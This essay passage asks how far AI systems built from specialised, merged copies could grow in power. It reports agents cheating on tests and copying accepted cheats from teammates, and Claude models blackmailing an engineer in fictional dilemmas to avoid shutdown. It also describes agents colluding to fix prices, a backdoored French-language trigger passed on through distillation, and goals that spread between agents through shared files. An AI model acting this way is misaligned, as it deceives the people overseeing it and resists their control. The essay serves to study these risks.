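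A real specialist would rarely be as bad as these teachers. Askin and colleagues also used one teacher at a time, so they did not measure how much one bad specialist would affect a student that also learned from nine sound ones. The low figure for mathematics suggests that a specialist teaching only technical subjects would pass on less than one that gives advice.

The same channel can also correct misalignment. Misaligned students taught by an aligned model returned almost to the original's behaviour, a more complete change than misaligned teachers had caused in aligned students. Liang and colleagues' merging recipe already includes a frozen teacher that keeps the student near its starting point, and a well-behaved original could be that teacher. Researchers are also learning to detect hidden traits without knowing what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026)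 describes a method in which one teacher writes several unrelated sets of training data and the original is fine-tuned separately on each. Most of the resulting weight changes vary from one set to the next, but a hidden trait produces almost the same small change every time.

### Cheating that spreads without training

Copies can pick up bad habits from one another even when their weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna.

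When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which marked any program that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of team members cheated in the first round, before the record contained any examples. Vaid traced most of this early cheating to one sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

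An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission, but the cheat itself also shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

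Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% of agents after three more rounds, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

This kind of drift is easier to undo than a change in the weights. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The drift also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

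To reset a team of copies, a developer has to clean their shared files as well as restart them, because a bad influence can persist in those files. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals that agents persuade one another to adopt through ordinary messages. Some agents saved such a goal in files, so it survived when their working memory was cleared and could eventually change what the whole group was trying to do. Agents explicitly warned about such goals did not adopt them.

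### Can good behaviour survive specialisation?

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, and some of it carries over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically. The models' alignment training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, and the team concluded that it had not prepared them to act as agents.

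A specialist could have the same problem if its new job is unlike anything in the original's alignment training. Developers also often give specialists their own names and roles, which might matter too. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues tested only the name, not the role.

Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The team then got the same result with a very different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This set was one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader test of behaviour.

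Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, especially alongside stories about AIs that behave admirably. They cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because many specialists are trained that way. But that reinforcement learning was general training for an assistant, and long training in one narrow job could have a different effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. What the original learns before its developer copies it can therefore shape how every specialist responds to later training.

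Not all alignment training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on the dilemmas improved scores on that test but not results on a broader audit. A specialist's good score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Groups of agents are even less well understood. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that although alignment had improved, researchers still understood very little of what AI agents do when many of them interact in realistic settings.

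A developer can also limit how much specialising changes the model. The gentler training that reduces forgetting should help with this too, as the lower learning rate did for GPT-4o. However, a model can stay close to the original overall and still lose alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which lost alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

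### A firm of people and a firm of copies

Human recruits have their own interests, and an employer can't read their thoughts or restore them to how they were on their first day. Institutions deal with this by having people check one another. A bookkeeper who wants to steal has to get past an auditor who gains nothing from the theft and could lose a licence over it. As Anthropic points out, AI agents don't yet have equivalents of reputations, courts or colleagues who remember them.

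Copies may also be too ready to cooperate with each other. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, they began to fix prices almost as soon as they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public list to match prices to the penny. Copies that collude like this might also be too lenient when auditing each other.

The largest difference is how flaws are distributed. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and a serious flaw, such as a willingness to falsify records, has a 1% chance of arising each time a person grows up or a developer trains a model.

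| Workforce | Chance that any worker has the flaw | Average number affected when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 identical copies | 1% | 100 |
| Ten copies in each of ten specialities, with the flaw arising during specialisation | 10% | 10 |

On average, each firm of 100 has one flawed worker. If a single dishonest worker can ruin the firm, identical copies are by far the safest choice. If the firm can survive one such worker but not a hundred, people are safer. Specialised copies are in between, although any flaw they inherit from the original is in all 100 of them.

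A developer can do far more than an employer to keep the 1% low. She can run a copy through thousands of tests before giving it any real work, and what she learns applies to every identical copy. If the copy fails, she can go back to the saved original or try to repair the copy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples.

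Testing can still miss a flaw that appears only under particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and a student model picked up part of the habit from number sequences. The student responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of the prompts with men's names or no names. Tests without women's names would have missed the habit. Copying an AI can pass such a flaw to every specialist, whereas hiring a person with a hidden flaw doesn't pass it to the rest of the staff.

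Drift weakens the argument for copying least when a developer specialises the copies once, tests them, and keeps their weights fixed. It weakens Patel's version much more, because his copies learn constantly on the job and the central model keeps absorbing what they learn. Each merge can then spread one specialist's bad habit to all later copies, so the developer has to test the specialists before each merge and the combined model after it. More specialities and more frequent merges require more testing. This makes cooperation and merging more expensive than Patel assumes, but probably still much cheaper than training and supervising thousands of people individually, provided that the tests catch the serious flaws.

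## What would still limit such a system, and how powerful would it be?

A developer who could specialise, merge and coordinate copies at almost no cost would still need computers to run them on, real problems for them to learn from, and people who can tell good work from bad. How powerful the system could become depends on how scarce these are and whether rivals can get them too.

### Computing power

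Every running copy uses computing power, so with a fixed supply, the more copies run, the less each can think. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $40 per million output tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives two ways to convert tokens into days of human work. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which was 100,000 to 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. The table shows how many copies of Fable 5.2 a budget of $96,000 a day would pay for, excluding the cost of the text they read.

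| Tokens each copy writes per day | Cost per copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | $9.60 | 10,000 |
| 800,000 | $32 | 3,000 |
| 8 million | $320 | 300 |

Even the most expensive of these copies costs less than a software engineer who earns $50 an hour. The developer can also pay twice the price for Anthropic's fast mode, which runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast, but the same budget would then cover half as many copies.

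Important decisions could use a lot of computing. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. At Fable's price, that would run about 40 million copies for a year at the human rate of thinking.

The hardware imposes a similar tradeoff. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, but one reading can serve many copies at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. If each of B copies reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the rack needs about

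$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\;\; 1.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Here 869 + 0.5B is the time to move data, and 1.5B is the time to do the arithmetic. With 435 copies, each writes about 920 tokens a second. Doubling to 870 copies slows each by only about a sixth, to about 770. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so doubling again to 1,740 copies halves each one's speed to about 380. Real racks produce roughly 60% as much as this idealised one. Copies that read more also fill the rack sooner, at about 130 copies if each reads 25,000 tokens.

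Any one firm can rent more racks, but there aren't enough for every firm to do so at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, grows about tenfold. It expects a shortage that would make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Even so, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

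Some work cannot use that many copies. Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine their results, and some steps have to wait for others. Adding engineers to a robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many are added. Trammell expects AI to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, because new copies don't need years of education and can share code and records. After that, the number would grow only as fast as developers found better ways to divide the work.

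Specialising the copies might help here. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks investment in fine-tuning and continual learning should eventually make teams of AIs more varied in their thinking than teams of people.

AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power of their own. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic formula for this problem. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of thinking, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress is

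$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The constant ρ measures how easily K and L can replace each other. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays fixed, then L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches (1/2)^(−5) = 32. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would therefore speed up progress by a factor of only about 30. But the limit is very sensitive to ρ. It would be 4 if ρ were −0.5, and more than 1,000 if ρ were −0.1.

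### Experience

A specialist needs problems to practise on and a way to find out how well it did. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI companies lack both for most kinds of work and cannot create them inside a data centre. Programming is an exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has plenty of descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Reed compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not solve this, because there may be no relevant examples.

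Reed objects to the obvious answer, simulating the work, because a simulation needs a grader, and a grader can reward the wrong thing. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people reveal what they want by what they choose, so some of the information that a simulated market would need does not exist until a real market produces it.

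A more ambitious answer is to build an AI that learns quickly enough to master any job soon after deployment. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a learning method that good without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

Reed warns that the essay makes "bombastic claims" and that its view of what data companies hold is partly a guess. Some later results fit the argument well. For example, OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem entirely within the data centre because a computer can check a proof. Other results are harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, up from 17.9% for the previous version. This rapid progress outside pure programming could come from better practice material as easily as from a more general ability to learn.

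Reed's own solution is to put AI to work throughout the economy, where copying gives it a large advantage over people. A person who answers 20 customer calls a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years handles 200,000 calls. Ten thousand copies answering 20 calls each could gather as much experience in one day. Epoch AI notes that millions of copies sharing what they learned could acquire missing skills very quickly.

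Gaining experience in parallel helps much less when each attempt depends on the result of the last. If a drug trial takes two years, a thousand copies could run a thousand trials at once, provided they had enough patients. But a programme of five trials, each based on the results of the one before, would still take ten years. The copies could choose better trials and waste less time between them, but they could not make patients recover or relapse any sooner.

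If real experience is scarce, whoever has it gains bargaining power. Reed thinks owners of detailed records of real work have far more power than they realise, and suggests that AI companies may respond by entering industries one at a time and doing the work themselves. They could build factories and have the workers wear cameras. That would give a company's copies the experience they need, but it would take as long and cost as much as building an ordinary business.

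### Expert judgement

Somebody also has to decide which specialists are worth making. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, argues that computing is often not the main obstacle. The cost of training a model grows with its number of weights multiplied by the amount of text it reads, and developers usually increase both together. Cost therefore grows with the square of the model's size. The computing that trains one model with 500 billion weights could instead train

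- (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion weights each
- (500/5)² = 10,000 models with 5 billion weights each.

Together, the 10,000 small models would have a hundred times as many weights as the large one. Each would be less capable in general, so Drexler expects a larger model to direct them. But an expert in each field would have to choose the model's training examples, judge its answers and recognise where it could not be trusted. If that took a month per model, the whole set would need more than 800 years of expert work.

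The people with this knowledge mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. AI companies have focused on skills their own staff can judge, above all programming. Drexler thinks this mismatch made it easier to train ever larger general models than to make thousands of specialised ones.

Drexler thinks the obstacle is disappearing, because companies now sell fine-tuning as a service and AI assistants can guide experts through preparing examples and tests. A cardiologist could then make a cardiology model without hiring an AI engineer. But the assistant mainly replaces the engineer, and a doctor still has to decide whether the model's plan for an unusual patient is sensible, unless the developer can wait to see how patients fare. Models may need less of this help as they become better judges, but for now the need for it limits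 how many good specialists a developer can make at once.

### Would groups of copies outcompete everyone else?

Some writers think that if a developer overcame these limits better than anyone else, a group of cooperating copies would take over more and more of the economy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) made this argument about uploads, computer copies of human minds. He called a group of related copies a superorganism if its members were willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims.

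Such a group could save the state of one of its members when it was working best. For each short job, it could start a fresh copy from that state and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Frequent replacement from a saved state would also limit drift in the copies' aims. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as a template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

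Competition would then drive out ordinary uploads. Suppose running an upload costs $10 a day and uploads have multiplied until their wages are also $10 a day. If each member of a superorganism produces $12 of work a day, the group can bid the price of computing up to $12, and ordinary uploads can no longer pay for the computing they need to run. A country could forbid such groups, but one that allowed them might soon become much richer than its neighbours.

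Shulman extended the argument to war. In his example, one country can destroy another with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who want to live would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism might regard the losses as routine because it could replace its lost members from saved copies. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some worldwide authority controlled the competition. The same abilities could help keep the peace, because countries could verify a treaty with joint teams of copies, then return each copy to its saved state so that it carried no secrets home.

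AI developers already delete copies whenever they like. That may give them an advantage over employers of people, but not over each other, since they can all do it.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Shulman had exaggerated the benefits of shared values and underestimated how hard they are to achieve. Parts of a brain share aims more fully than members of a family do, and members of a firm more fully than citizens of a country. If shared values were easy to achieve and a decisive advantage, large groups should share them more by now. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

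Hanson objected that a mind's values might be hard to separate from the rest of it, whereas Shulman's argument seemed to treat them as a small file that could be identical in every copy. Copies' values might also change as they adapted to different circumstances, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Evolution and culture have long made people loyal to their teams, so making minds even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

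Hanson also objects that there is a tradeoff between breadth and peak skill. If one central mind sends out only short-lived copies, the group loses much of what its workers could have invented. If the copies last long enough to specialise, there may be no easy way to merge them, and the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best mind for that job. This objection is weaker for neural networks than for uploads, because Liang and colleagues put nearly all the gains of six specialists back into one model, though nobody has done this for every job in an economy.

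Hanson also thought that ordinary institutions could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers who were not part of any superorganism have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. Uploads could agree before their creation how long they would live and what would happen when their money ran out. They would already need property rights to stop other families of copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family would take little extra effort.

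He accepted that many workers in one trade would probably be copies of one highly trained mind and would cooperate somewhat better as a result, but he saw no reason for this to produce an organisation that ran the world. His reply works best where courts can enforce agreements, so it is weaker in Shulman's example of war, where no court could stop the first strike.

### How large could a firm of copies grow?

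Patel's conclusion falls between theirs and draws on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. Buying something on the market means finding a supplier, agreeing on a contract and checking the result. A firm avoids these transaction costs by doing the work itself, but then has to manage it. It should keep growing as long as managing one more task costs less than buying it from someone else. Since copies would be much easier to manage than people, Patel expects AI firms to become much larger than today's firms.

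AI firms could also reproduce. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations do not copy themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations are made of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could duplicate a whole successful team, including how its members work together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

But AI may also make markets cheaper to use. Suppose a firm needs a translation that costs $10 to produce, plus $5 to manage internally or $3 to arrange with a supplier. The firm buys it. If copies cut the cost of managing to $1, the firm does the work itself. If AI agents also cut the cost of dealing with suppliers to 50 cents, the firm buys the translation again. Firms grow only if AI reduces the cost of managing work by more than it reduces the cost of trading. Patel has a reason to expect this, since a firm's own copies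 could exchange internal states that an outsider's model couldn't interpret. Firms that use the same model would have less of an advantage over one another.

Patel also explains why one firm might not absorb the whole economy. A firm can plan efficiently for the wrong goal, so it needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide. A firm that grew too large could lose touch with what customers want. Reed has the same worry about an AI that improves only against its own tests. Patel acknowledges that faster feedback might let much larger firms avoid the problem.

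He also expects data and other intellectual property to protect firms from one another. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or in his scenario copy equally skilled ones, but would still lack the driving data that trained Tesla's software. A giant AI firm's own data would protect it from newcomers, but other companies' data would keep it out of their industries.

### Many services and several rivals

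Drexler expects that the ability to divide and direct work will spread rather than stay inside one giant firm. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, general models become one kind of specialist among many, which interprets a request and sends its parts to the others. An example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. People with specialised knowledge built it mostly from other people's work.

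In this picture, organisations with little computing power but a lot of knowledge can contribute their own specialists, and models from different groups can check one another. People set the system's goals and AI services carry them out. Drexler thinks this could produce superintelligent results without creating a single superintelligent AI that might escape control. A directing model would need to know what to ask for but not how to do everything, so its developers could withhold dangerous knowledge from it.

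This arrangement could still concentrate power. Drexler notes that a model with few abilities could direct enormous resources. Whoever controlled that model could have much of the power of a giant firm without owning any of the specialists. Human direction could also become a formality if the system did years of work between human decisions.

Sutskever expects competition to survive too. He told Patel that the most likely outcome is several very powerful AIs "being created roughly at the same time". In the past, when one company made an advance, others hurried to produce something similar and prices fell, and he expects this to continue. Rivals may not learn how a successful product works from its release, but they will see that something different is possible and try to work out how. He also expects companies to occupy separate niches, where a superintelligent AI could be narrow and still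 useful.

Later in the interview, he suggests that competition can make the AIs more varied. Current models resemble one another because companies train them on much the same text, and they begin to differ only in later training. If agents can see what their competitors are trying, they have a reason to try something else. On this view, rival companies might develop a wider range of specialists than one company would.

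### If rivals can copy too

Copying gives a lasting advantage only to those who can do it better or sooner than others, and many organisations can do it now. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and specialise, is about six months behind the leaders, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, rivals could buy today's performance in six months for about 28% of its present price.

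Computing power is less evenly spread. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But no single laboratory dominates the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, this could change significantly within a few years, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing.

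Human institutions can use copies too, so AI companies would not be the only ones with that advantage. A hospital that rents AI medical specialists gets much of the benefit of their shared training, and can add its own patients' records and its doctors' judgement. An AI company competing with that hospital would still have cheaper computing, and perhaps a better model that it had not released.

### An expert, a firm and a society

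A system of copies could be far more capable than any person but still no more capable than a company, let alone a whole society. No human expert knows as many subjects as a single current model, and none can work in ten thousand places at once. In any one job, though, the expert may still be more reliable. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

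A human firm already employs specialists, so breadth alone gives the copies no advantage over it. They would have to be cheaper, faster or more numerous. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers on the tasks that AI could do, with a plausible range of 400,000 to 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million workers. A firm's strengths are its customers, its private records and its experience of what goes wrong, and it can rent copies to make up for some of its weaknesses.

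Society as a whole is a much stronger competitor. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading-model agents at once. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 100 to 510 million people on eight-hour days. The world has more than 3 billion workers, and many companies would own the agents. A developer who controlled a tenth of the agents would have the working hours of 10 to 51 million people. Each agent might do far more in an hour than a person could, but the rest of society would have the other nine-tenths of the agents and all the people.

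To overpower everyone else, she would probably need to make a temporary lead permanent, and whether she could depends on how fast her system grows. Shulman thought that an economy of uploads might double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, a country six months ahead of an equal rival would be about 90 times as large. If it doubled once a year, the country would be only 1.4 times as large. Slow experiments, scarce chips and work that cannot be divided make the faster case less likely, but they would have to slow the leader a great deal to make a six-month lead harmless. Sutskever thinks that an AI running on a continent-sized computer cluster could be so powerful that some agreement to restrain it would be good.
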